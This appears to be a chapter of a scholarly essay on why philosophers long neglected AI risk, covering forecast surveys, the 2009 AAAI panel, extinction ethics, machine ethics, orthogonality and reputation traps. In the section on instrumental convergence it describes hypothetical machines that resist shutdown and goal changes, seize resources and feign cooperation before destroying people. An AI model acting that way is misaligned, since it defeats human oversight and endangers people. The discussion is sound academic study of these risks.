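The forecasters' dates for AI commonly differed by fifty years. "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" tested two popular theories about why. The first is that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death. The paper rejected this theory because, of the 55 predictions for which it could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. The second is that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away, near enough to make their work seem relevant and too far off to embarrass them. The data fit this theory better. Of 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34 per cent) placed AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 (39 per cent) by non-experts. Fifteen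 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be wrong. Katja Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that studies forecasts of this kind. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column recording who was an expert. The authors had apparently used a column headed "expert authority", which recorded how a forecaster had reached a prediction. I. J. Good, Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction, and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters again, this time separating researchers who aim directly at artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers:

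| Forecasters | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The data are sparse, as Armstrong warned, but if they are roughly right, "always twenty years away" describes the forecasts of AGI researchers and futurists much better than those of the rest of the field. Futurists also wrote the popular books, so an academic who knew the forecasts mainly from those books would have seen an unusually optimistic sample. Published predictions are biased in any case, because people who have no idea when AI will arrive seldom publish a date.

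Armstrong and Sotala also gave a reason to expect poor forecasts, and the spreadsheet error does not affect it. Experts do well at repeated tasks where they soon find out whether they were right, and nobody gets that kind of feedback about the first human-level AI. Forecasting is also harder when the remaining work requires new insights rather than what Armstrong and Sotala call "grind". A manager can estimate how long a large team will need to finish a video game, but mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century conjecture, even though that goal is more precisely defined than human-level AI.

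### The survey of 2012–13

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to get around the bias of published predictions by asking people directly. They sent a short questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups:

- **PT-AI:** participants in Müller's 2011 conference in Thessaloniki, most of them theorists and many of them critical of claims about easy progress.
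- **AGI:** participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford in December 2012.
- **EETN:** members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, all published researchers.
- **TOP100:** the hundred most cited living authors in AI.

Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Then, assuming that it would exist at some point, they divided 100 per cent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The dates below are medians and the last two columns are means.

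| Group | Replies | 50% chance by | 90% chance by | On balance bad | Existential catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 12% | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 13% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 13% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 13% | 18% |

The survey's headline was that experts see about a one in three chance of a bad or extremely bad result. But 42 per cent of the replies came from the AGI group, and the figure was about one in five in the two groups of mainstream AI researchers. The headline also applies this probability to superintelligence, though the question was about high-level machine intelligence, which needs only to match a typical human.

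The PT-AI group is the most relevant to the history of philosophy. Its members expected high-level machine intelligence at about the same time as the most cited AI researchers, but thought existential catastrophe more than twice as likely. So these theorists, at least, did not think the prospect too remote to worry about. But they are a poor sample of philosophers in general. Only 20 respondents across all four groups named philosophy as their discipline, compared with 107 who named computer science, and people who travel to a conference on the theory of AI are already interested in it. They also answered in November 2012 or later, when philosophers had already begun to discuss the danger.

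Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the 2011 conference, refused to take part in the survey. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he wrote, and he thought that even formulating the questions showed bias. If others with his opinions also stayed away, the medians are too early. To check, the researchers chose 28 people from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups who had not replied and pressed them to answer, but only three did. The two from TOP100 gave earlier dates than their group's median and the one from PT-AI gave later dates, so the check was inconclusive. The survey's averages also excluded anyone who ticked "never". For the 90 per cent question that was 28 people, and counting them would probably have moved the median well past 2075.

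The wording may have affected the answers too. Müller and Bostrom coined a new term because they worried that phrases such as "singularity" would put off some respondents and attract others. But in their letter to the TOP100 group, they said that Bostrom would use the results in a forthcoming book and gave its title, which includes the word "Dangers". They admitted that they should have specified what they meant by "most" professions.

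The answers may depend heavily on the definition. In an earlier poll, in 2006, the organisers of a conference at Dartmouth College for AI's fiftieth anniversary asked when machines would be able to simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning. Of 123 people who answered, 41 per cent chose "never" and another 41 per cent chose more than fifty years. In the later survey, only 4 per cent thought that the probability of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50 per cent. The respondents and years were different, so it isn't certain that the wording explains the whole gap, but a machine that can do most jobs is a much lower bar than one that reproduces every aspect of a mind.

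Müller and Bostrom wrote that they aimed to gauge perceptions, and they did not offer the dates as well-founded predictions. That is the right way to read the dates, since there is little reason, as Armstrong and Sotala had argued, to expect anyone to be good at predicting them.

### Whether philosophers were following AI researchers

Philosophers who looked to AI researchers for guidance would have found long timelines but disagreement about the danger. In 1972, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists. According to Müller and Bostrom, the most common answer on timing was more than fifty years. Michie also asked about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. At the Dartmouth conference of 2006, a large majority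 of those asked said human-level AI was more than half a century away or out of reach.

The nearest thing to an official opinion came just before Chalmers published his paper. In 2008, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers on long-term AI futures. In its published terms of reference, AAAI asked the panel to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties about long-term futures". After months of calls and emails, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had discussed the risks of recombinant DNA in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The biologists had met during a moratorium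 on their research, whereas AI researchers found their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

The group that considered these questions suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But the interim report gives no probability and hardly any argument for that comfort. Some members also wanted more research to define "intelligence explosion" and distinguish its possible forms. Philosophers are trained for that kind of work, and Chalmers did a good deal of it the following year. So anyone who followed the panel closely had a reason to start on the subject.

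Some people working on the ethics of machines did follow the panel. *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen 2009) reported on it that July, on a blog about artificial moral agents. Margaret Boden, who had written on AI as a philosopher and cognitive scientist, was a member of the panel. In 2012, the collection *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted the chairs' report, *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman 2012). This is evidence that a few specialists knew of the panel's scepticism, but not that philosophers in general had adopted it.

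Dreyfus and Floridi did not defer to experts. Dreyfus built much of his career on telling AI researchers they were wrong, and Floridi warned readers against trusting experts' predictions at all. Other philosophers may have deferred without saying so, since people who neglect a subject rarely publish their reasons. This seems plausible to me for those who knew little about AI, but nobody has shown it.

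AI researchers soon began to change their minds. Selman recalled that the panel had generally felt that the field needed careful study but no urgent action, and that the warnings from outside were too alarmist. Five years later, he reported that "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their views. The main cause was that machine perception had begun to work, so robots could use planning and reasoning techniques that earlier researchers had developed on the assumption that another system would handle perception.

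### What follows from an uncertain date

Philosophers had good grounds for thinking the date of AI's arrival uncertain, but that did not necessarily justify leaving the subject alone. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that we should greatly widen our uncertainty about when AI will arrive, and a wider range includes more early dates as well as more late ones. Concluding that AI would not arrive soon required further evidence, such as Dreyfus's claim that the methods of the day had reached a dead end.

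The TOP100 researchers gave a median date of 2050 for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, and on average an 8 per cent chance that such a machine would lead to existential catastrophe. Multiplying the even chance by the 8 per cent gives a chance of about 4 per cent that by 2050 people will have built a machine that eventually leads to such a catastrophe. This estimate is crude, since it mixes a median with a mean and only 29 people answered, but it is several times the 1 per cent that Chalmers thought enough to justify some research.

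One better defence of the neglect than uncertainty alone is that research done too early is wasted, because nobody knows what the machines will be like. This argument has some force for engineering, but less for questions about what goals we would want a machine to have. It also depends on having enough warning to start later, and the researchers on the 2009 panel did not foresee how much their field would change within five years. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, thought that studying the loss of control was worthwhile whatever the result, since it might show that the feared outcomes are infeasible or help people make them less likely.

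Another defence is that there were more important things to do. Floridi called the worry a "rich-world preoccupation" that distracts people from famine, poverty and environmental disasters. This would be a serious objection to moving a large part of the world's research effort into the subject. It is less convincing about a few philosophers, most of whom were not working on famine either. (How to weigh a small chance of an enormous loss against harms that are already happening is a question for moral philosophy.)

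Philosophers also don't usually require something to be likely before they think about it. The 2009 PhilPapers survey included questions about zombies and teletransporters, which hardly anyone expects to encounter. A philosopher could reply that these thought experiments test our concepts, whereas a warning is worth heeding only if the danger is fairly probable. I think that is a fair reason for not issuing warnings. But philosophers could still have asked, without predicting anything, what would go wrong if people built such a machine and whether they could prevent it.

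## Moral philosophy treated extinction and machines separately

By 2010, moral philosophers already had most of the ideas they needed to judge a small chance of an enormous loss. Some had written about why human extinction would be so bad, and others about how to make machines behave well. But each group wrote little about the other's subject.

### Parfit and Leslie on extinction

The Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compared three outcomes:

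1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between the first two. If we count only deaths, they are right, since the last 1 per cent adds little to the total. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the survivors of the first could have descendants. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If civilisation's whole possible history lasted a day, only a fraction of a second would have passed.

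The argument assumes that the survivors would recover, that later lives would be worth living, and that it would be a loss if nobody lived them. The argument does not depend on the cause of extinction. Parfit wrote about nuclear war because that was how people could destroy mankind in 1984, but someone who feared Good's ultraintelligent machine could have made the same comparison.

Dancy (2020), in *Derek Parfit*, writes that after the book's publication Parfit was among the three or four most respected moral philosophers of his time. But the comparison takes up about a page near the end of a long book, and the same part contains puzzles that gave theorists plenty of other work. Kitcher (2000), in *Parfit's Puzzle*, discussed one of them. If the value of a world is the total of whatever makes its people's lives worth living, then a world of ten billion people with excellent lives is worse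 than a world with vastly more people whose lives are barely worth living. A philosopher who found this absurd had a reason to distrust any argument that adds up future lives.

John Leslie did connect extinction with machines in *The End of the World* (1996), but only briefly. His long list of hazards included war, disease, asteroids and physics experiments. He also considered that computers might start a nuclear war by mistake, that networks people had come to depend on might break down, and that intelligent machines might replace people. He counted some moral theories as hazards too, such as the theory that we have no duty to bring more people into existence. He put humanity's chance of surviving the next five centuries at perhaps 70 per cent.

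Philosophers mostly argued about another part of Leslie's book, the "doomsday argument". If humanity is going to last for millions of years, the people alive now are among the very first who will ever live. Leslie thought it would be surprising to find ourselves so early, and that we should therefore raise our estimate of the chance that humanity will end soon. This is a puzzle about probability, and philosophers could debate it without considering what might cause extinction.

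### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, gave a much larger estimate of what we would lose through extinction. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. If each could support 10^10 people, 10^23 people could live there at once. We therefore lose more than ten trillion possible lives for every second we delay settling it.

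Bostrom concluded from this that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

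Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" appeared in *Utilitas*, a journal that specialists in utilitarianism read. It mentions the singularity only as a hope, because it might let people now alive survive long enough to enjoy the settled galaxies. The paper cites Bostrom's 2002 article, which lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the existential risks, but a reader who did not look up that article would not have learned that machines were one of the dangers.

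In the 2013 article that included his count of papers, Bostrom also made two calculations. For the cautious one, he assumed that a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, which gives 10^18 years of life, or 10^16 lives of about a hundred years. For the bolder one, he included minds running on computers throughout the reachable universe, and assumed only a 1 per cent chance that this estimate was correct.

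| | People on Earth only | Computer minds included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible future lives | 10^16 | 10^52 |
| Chance that the estimate is correct | treated as certain | 1% |
| Reduction in existential risk | 10^-8 (a millionth of a percentage point) | 10^-20 (a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point) |
| Expected gain in lives | 10^8 | 10^30 |

The cautious calculation values a reduction in risk too small to measure at a hundred million lives. For the bolder calculation, Bostrom gave the value as "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", which is 10^20 lives. A reader on an online forum spotted the discrepancy in *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and a second reader confirmed that Bostrom had understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. The slip doesn't weaken his conclusion, but it suggests that people have little feel for numbers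 this large.

Bostrom inferred a rule of thumb, "maxipok", that people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Even people who care mostly about the far future can reject this rule. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the long-run future are about as valuable as preventing such a catastrophe.

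### People who may never exist

Many philosophers would object that nearly all the lives in these calculations belong to people who will exist only if we avoid extinction. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, later generations never exist, so extinction is not worse for them.

This view still allows duties to the future. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagined a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands. The same people would have been born whether or not he checked it, so his laziness makes them worse off. Extinction is different because it leaves no victims in later centuries. James Lenman argued in 2002 that it matters little when humanity ends, as long as it isn't too soon.

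One reply is that extinction would also kill everyone alive at the time. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that it would take an average of 40 years from each of six billion people, and he compared this to disasters such as world poverty and hunger. Reducing the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth 60 million lives, each with 40 years left. That is far below 10^16, but enough to justify some research. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* reaches a similar conclusion from a rough cost-benefit estimate, but concedes that reducing existential risk is probably not the best way for someone with a person-affecting view to spend money.

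Another reason to worry about extinction did not depend on counting future lives. Robert Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, discussed Parfit's book at length and rejected much of its impersonal approach to ethics. But Adams thought that we owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, which includes the search for knowledge, the arts and the hope that our grandchildren will have grandchildren. Extinction would end that project, so a philosopher who disliked utilitarianism could still have taken the danger seriously.

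### Very small chances of enormous stakes

Bostrom himself set out another objection in a short 2009 dialogue called "Pascal's Mugging", a name that came from Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute. A mugger who has no weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal is almost certain the mugger is lying, so the mugger raises the offer. Suppose Pascal sees one chance in 10^15 that the mugger will deliver, and the promised reward is worth 10^17 wallets. The expected payoff is a hundred wallets, so if Pascal decides by multiplying probability by value, he has to hand over his wallet.

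The 2013 calculation with a risk reduction of 10^-20 has the same form. Bostrom knew this was a problem and, in a note, set aside "extremely small chances" as an unresolved issue. Philosophers could reasonably refuse to let such calculations decide what to do.

But the case for studying dangerous machines did not depend on tiny probabilities. Chalmers thought human-level AI more likely than not by 2100. Bostrom reported that people who had examined existential risk typically put the total risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though he warned that these estimates were highly subjective. If the chance of disaster is a few per cent, somebody should look into it, and we don't need astronomical numbers to justify that. The objection has some force against one philosopher's decision to spend a career on the subject, because the chance that one person's work prevents a catastrophe may be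 very small, but it has less force against a whole profession's decision to put a few people on it.

The astronomical numbers may also be inflated, as David Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. They depend heavily on the risk of extinction in later centuries. Suppose that risk is 20 per cent in every century, including this one. Humanity can then expect to survive about four more centuries. Halving the risk in this century only raises the expectation to four and a half. With a billion people alive at a time, the gain is half a billion lives, whereas Bostrom's cautious method would give 10^15 lives for the same reduction of ten percentage points.

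The larger figure holds only if the risk later falls almost to zero. Bostrom gave two reasons to expect this. Once people have self-sustaining colonies in space, no disaster on a single planet can kill everyone, and there may eventually be few dangerous technologies left to discover. These reasons are respectable but speculative, and the size of the result depends almost entirely on them.

### Machine ethics

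Meanwhile, other philosophers were working on how machines should behave. In a 2006 paper, *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, James Moor of Dartmouth College sorted machines into four kinds. An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose use has moral effects, like the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in Qatar's camel races. An *implicit ethical agent*, such as an aeroplane's autopilot, behaves well because its designers built in safeguards. An *explicit ethical agent* represents moral considerations and uses them to work out what to do. A *full ethical agent* can also justify its decisions and has the consciousness and free will that we usually attribute to an adult human.

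Moor wanted researchers to work on explicit ethical agents, which they could do without settling whether a machine could ever be a full ethical agent. He thought that more powerful machines would need a more powerful machine ethics. This view is close to Good's proviso about docility, but Moor did not discuss superintelligence or the loss of control.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen went further in *Moral Machines* (2009), which compared two ways of making a machine moral. Programmers can work "top-down" from a theory such as utilitarianism or a set of rules, but the machine may be unable to predict all the consequences, or the rules may conflict. They can also work "bottom-up" and let the machine learn from experience, somewhat as a child does, but then it is hard to know exactly what it has learned. Wallach and Allen favoured a mixture. They predicted that within a few years a computer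 acting without human oversight would cause a catastrophic incident. They briefly discussed superintelligence, including Yudkowsky's proposals for "Friendly AI", but concentrated on the limited systems that engineers might soon build.

This was a sensible choice if the aim was to help engineers, but it left out what made Good's machine so worrying. If a hospital robot applies a rule about consent too rigidly, the nurses complain and somebody changes the rule. But an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom pointed out, leaves no opportunity to learn from failure. The philosophers of machine ethics who knew how a machine might go wrong worked separately from the writers on extinction who knew why one mistake might matter more than all the others.

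When Chalmers discussed how to give machines good values in 2010, he directed readers to *Creating Friendly AI*, a book-length document on the Singularity Institute's website, for a "far more extensive treatment". He also cited a few other works, including *Moral Machines*. So the fullest account he knew of came from outside the universities.

The separation of the two literatures is more a description of the neglect than an explanation for it. Readers of Parfit were free to think about machines, as Leslie and Bostrom both had. Specialisation is probably part of the explanation, since population ethics and computer ethics require different training. Some philosophers may also have expected a machine far more intelligent than us to be morally better too, and so seen no need to connect the two subjects.

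### Whether intelligence brings good values

Chalmers traced the disagreement over whether more intelligent machines would have better values to David Hume and Immanuel Kant. On Hume's view, value is independent of rationality, so a system could have any values, however intelligent and rational it was. Kant held that some values are more rational than others and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant is right, and if intelligence goes along with rationality, we can expect an intelligence explosion to bring a "morality explosion", and the resulting machines would presumably be benign.

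The Kantian view is only partly reassuring, since a machine that corrected its values by reason might also reject the ones we had given it. The argument could also fail if a machine could be intelligent without being rational, or if Kant's sort of rationality already includes morality, in which case intelligence alone would not be enough to produce that rationality. Chalmers leaned towards Hume but was not certain, and he remarked that this old dispute might have enormous practical consequences. He named no contemporary philosopher who had dismissed the danger on Kantian grounds, so it is hard to tell how much the Kantian assumption contributed to the delay.

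Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed the Humean side into the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake). There are a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that lacks the memory for a complicated goal, or a mind that might not stay intelligent for long because it urgently wants to be stupid. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means to ends. A program that is good at searching for plans can rank them by how many patients they cure or by how many paperclips they produce.

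The thesis could hold even if Hume were wrong and some moral beliefs did motivate anyone who held them. An intelligent machine might never form those beliefs, or it might have another desire strong enough to override them. Bostrom borrowed Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom did not need to disagree, because the man might still be excellent at planning, and a machine's skill at planning determines what it can do to us.

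The thesis concerns only what is possible, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises people for treating it as a claim about what is likely. In his paper, Bostrom concluded only that we can't simply assume a superintelligence will share the values we associate with wisdom, though he added that it would probably be easier to build a machine that cares only about the decimals of pi than one with human values. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) points out that the thesis might mean that almost any goal can go with almost any intelligence in every environment, or only that each such combination is possible in some environment. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a powerful neighbour could heavily penalise an agent for keeping some goals.

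*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the thesis more completely. It argues that intelligence evolved to serve organisms' needs, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. It also calls the story of a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips highly unrealistic. The argument is a reason to doubt that evolved minds can have just any goal, but a weaker reason to feel safe, since values that serve one animal's survival need not include the welfare of any other.

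### Why a harmless goal might lead to harm

Russell's point that a capable system will favour keeping itself running and gathering resources is an instance of Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence. Some means are useful for almost any end, so agents with very different final goals have reasons to pursue them. Take the machine that wants only to calculate decimals of pi. It will calculate more of them if:

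- it keeps running
- nobody changes its goal
- it improves its own reasoning
- it develops better technology
- it obtains more matter and energy.

People are made of matter that the machine could use, and they might try to switch it off. It may cooperate with them while this helps it compute decimals, and destroy them once it expects to compute more by doing so.

A modest goal does not reliably make a machine safe. Bostrom imagined a machine that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can keep using extra resources to check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the machine never has a reason to stop if using resources has no downside for it and it has no better use for them.

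Bostrom disliked calling such reasons "drives". Most people have good reasons to fill out their tax returns, he observed, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so. He also listed exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it, or decline to learn something that isn't worth the effort. If an agent has equally powerful rivals, they may already have secured all the resources. The case for unlimited expansion applies mainly to a superintelligence that has no serious opposition.

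### Müller and Cannon's objection

Vincent Müller, who organised the PT-AI conferences, later argued that this reasoning contains an equivocation. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed the standard case as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
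3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In premise 1, it means *general* intelligence, the whole range of human abilities and more. In premise 2, it means *instrumental* intelligence, skill in reaching a given goal. Human abilities include reflecting on our goals and sometimes revising them for ethical reasons. A machine that surpassed us in everything could presumably do this too, so we can't assume it would keep the goal of making paperclips. If "intelligence" has the instrumental meaning in both premises, it's unclear why the machine would escape our control. A chess program plays far better than any person but has no information about anything beyond the board. They still think instrumental AI could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

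Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agreed that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but asked what standard it would use to judge that goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would still have paperclips as its goal, so it would choose whichever option led to more paperclips, which would usually mean keeping its current goal. It might switch if a stronger machine threatened to destroy all its paperclips unless it did, and promised a huge number of them if it obeyed, but it would still be switching for the sake of paperclips.

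This works well for a machine with one fixed goal that governs everything it does. Chalmers had already noted that AI systems need not all be built that way, and that people may not be either. A machine with several loosely ranked goals might revise some of them on reflection, as we do. Häggström also left open whether there are objective moral truths that could change a machine's goals. So Müller and Cannon are right that the argument needs a further premise about how a superintelligence would treat its own goals. But to show that we are safe, they would need to show that the machine would revise its goals and that the new ones would be good for us. The fact that people sometimes change their minds about ethics does not establish either.

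## Reputation, careers and research money

Chalmers suggested that the speculative flavour of the singularity had perhaps caused academics to resist it, but he didn't explain what was wrong with being speculative. Philosophers might have judged the argument too weak to deserve an article. They might also have found it interesting but worried about what their colleagues would think of them for writing about it, and only this second reason concerns reputation. Philosophers forgive a good deal of speculation from one another, and Chalmers had made his own name partly with an argument about philosophical zombies, but the singularity was a topic that had developed mostly outside universities.

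### How a reputation trap works

Huw Price, one of CSER's founders, gave the fullest account of how a topic's bad name can keep scholars away. He used the term "reputation trap" in a 2015 essay for the magazine Aeon, which Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, reprinted with later pieces and some reflections. In outline, the trap works like this:

1. A subject gets a bad name, for example because other laboratories fail to reproduce a famous result.
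2. Anyone who approaches the subject with an open mind risks getting a bad name too.
3. Respectable scholars therefore stay away and do not read the new work.
4. The people who remain are already disreputable, so their evidence and arguments persuade nobody.
5. Outsiders notice that no respectable scholar works on the subject, and take this as confirmation that there is nothing in it.

Concern for reputation can keep a subject neglected even if nobody is stupid or dishonest. A person who can't assess a subject herself usually does well to ask whether competent people take it seriously. But if those people are all taking their cues from one another, she can learn very little from their silence. Price thought reputation was indispensable for quality control in science, but that it works badly in a few special cases.

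A trap can also make a subject worse. *Gatekeeping* (Messinger, Metzler and Price, 2026) quotes a 1994 essay by the physicist David Goodstein on cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place at around room temperature. Goodstein observed that refereed journals almost never published papers on the subject, so the papers missed the criticism that referees provide. The researchers felt under siege and seldom criticised one another, for fear of helping their enemies, and crackpots flourished. After some years, an outsider who looked at the field would have found plenty of bad work. Something similar may have happened to work on the danger of machine intelligence. Much of the early writing appeared on the Singularity Institute's own website without the improvements that journal referees might have prompted, and a philosopher used to journal articles could easily have concluded that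 the ideas were as amateurish as the presentation.

Price applied this way of thinking to catastrophic risks before he had a name for it. In spring 2012 he was discussing plans for a Cambridge centre with Martin Rees, Jaan Tallinn and others. He remarked to Rees that people regarded some of the issues they wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, but said that this was why the project was important, since serious risks might be getting too little attention as a result. From then on, according to Price, the founders thought of the centre partly as a "reputational counterweight". They would lend the reputations of Cambridge and their distinguished supporters to neglected subjects, then find out which deserved attention and which could safely stay on the fringes.

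The conversation is good evidence of what two senior academics believed about the subject's reputation in 2012, but weaker evidence that the reputation had kept anyone away. In 2017 the centre held a workshop at Trinity College on risk and the culture of science, and invited some "mavericks" who felt they had met such problems in their own work. Their fields included AI risk, nanotechnology, geoengineering and cold fusion. So at least one person who worked on AI risk reported this experience, though the organisers had chosen the speakers because they had such stories.

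### What it costs to dismiss a warning wrongly

Price thought reputation traps do the most harm when the subject is a possible catastrophe, because ignoring a true warning may lead to enormous loss, while investigating a false one wastes some time and money. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) takes the general principle from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argued that we expect people to consider the consequences of their errors. An emergency room admits many patients who turn out to be fine, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts accept the opposite kind of error and let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse.

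The larger the possible loss, the less probable a warning has to be to justify a study. Suppose a study costs £1 million and will prevent a loss if the warning is true. The study is worth its cost if the probability that the warning is true, multiplied by the loss prevented, exceeds £1 million. That probability has to be above 10 per cent if the loss is £10 million, but only above one in 10,000 if the loss is £10 billion.

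Price thought we should accept only a very small risk from AI. He noted that NASA's managers had aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 Space Shuttle launches, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed put the real risk at about one in 100. Because only seven people died when *Challenger* exploded in 1986, Price looked for a stricter standard and chose commercial aviation. It has about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in 10 million flights. He proposed this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that threatens the species.

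Unlike airline accidents, though, AI catastrophes can't be counted, and it is hard to see what evidence could bring an honest estimate for any speculative danger below one in 10 million. Almost every catastrophe that someone can describe would then exceed the threshold, and a university can't study them all. Price recognized this difficulty in the 2015 essay, where he asked whether scientists could avoid harmful reputation traps without "opening the floodgates" and said he wasn't sure. The best reply is probably that passing such a low threshold should justify only a short first look, after which most subjects will go no further. He and Rees had planned roughly this approach for Cambridge.

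The argument also works better for research than for action. A government that restricted AI because of a false warning might lose valuable medicines or technologies, which are worth far more than a few salaries. Philosophers before 2010 were not deciding whether to restrict anything, so a false alarm would have wasted only the salaries.

Price wrote in response to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. He complained that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss the worry with the confidence required, especially when some of the field's leading scientists shared it. He also saw no reason why people couldn't attend to both kinds of risk. The editors also wrote of "fearmongering narratives" and questioned the motives of people who raised the alarm. That goes somewhat beyond setting priorities, which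 they could have defended by replying that attention is limited. Even in 2023, an author who raised the subject could expect some scorn from a respected journal.

### FHI's first five years

Price's argument explains why a reputation trap would matter, but it isn't evidence that philosophers were ever in one. Some evidence comes from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Sandberg (2024), who worked there for most of its life, recalled in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005–2024*, that funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. James Martin, the donor behind the Oxford school that housed the institute, provided its first money, initially for three years.

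In these early years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides its director, Bostrom. They felt strong pressure to write "academically legible" papers, and sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to bring in funding and fit in with the academics around them. The hiring panels included faculty from outside the institute, so a candidate's work had to make sense to them as well. The first major project, funded by the European Union from 2006 to 2008, was about the ethics of human enhancement. FHI's part was to study ways of improving people's mental abilities.

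Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. Sandberg conceded that a fair amount of this work may have served the grants more than the institute's main purpose. He quoted an internal FHI complaint that, without enough private donations, "we have to chase academic funding pots". Members had discussed existential risk from AI for years and counted it among the risks that worried them most, but it was not yet a core part of their academic research.

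This is the most useful evidence for the fourth explanation because it describes people who already believed in the danger and still published mostly on other things. If incentives could draw even Bostrom's institute toward other topics, they could surely discourage a lecturer who was merely curious. Sandberg warned that his history would be biased and incomplete, and he was recalling events from more than fifteen years earlier, but the enhancement grant and the list of publications do not depend on his memory.

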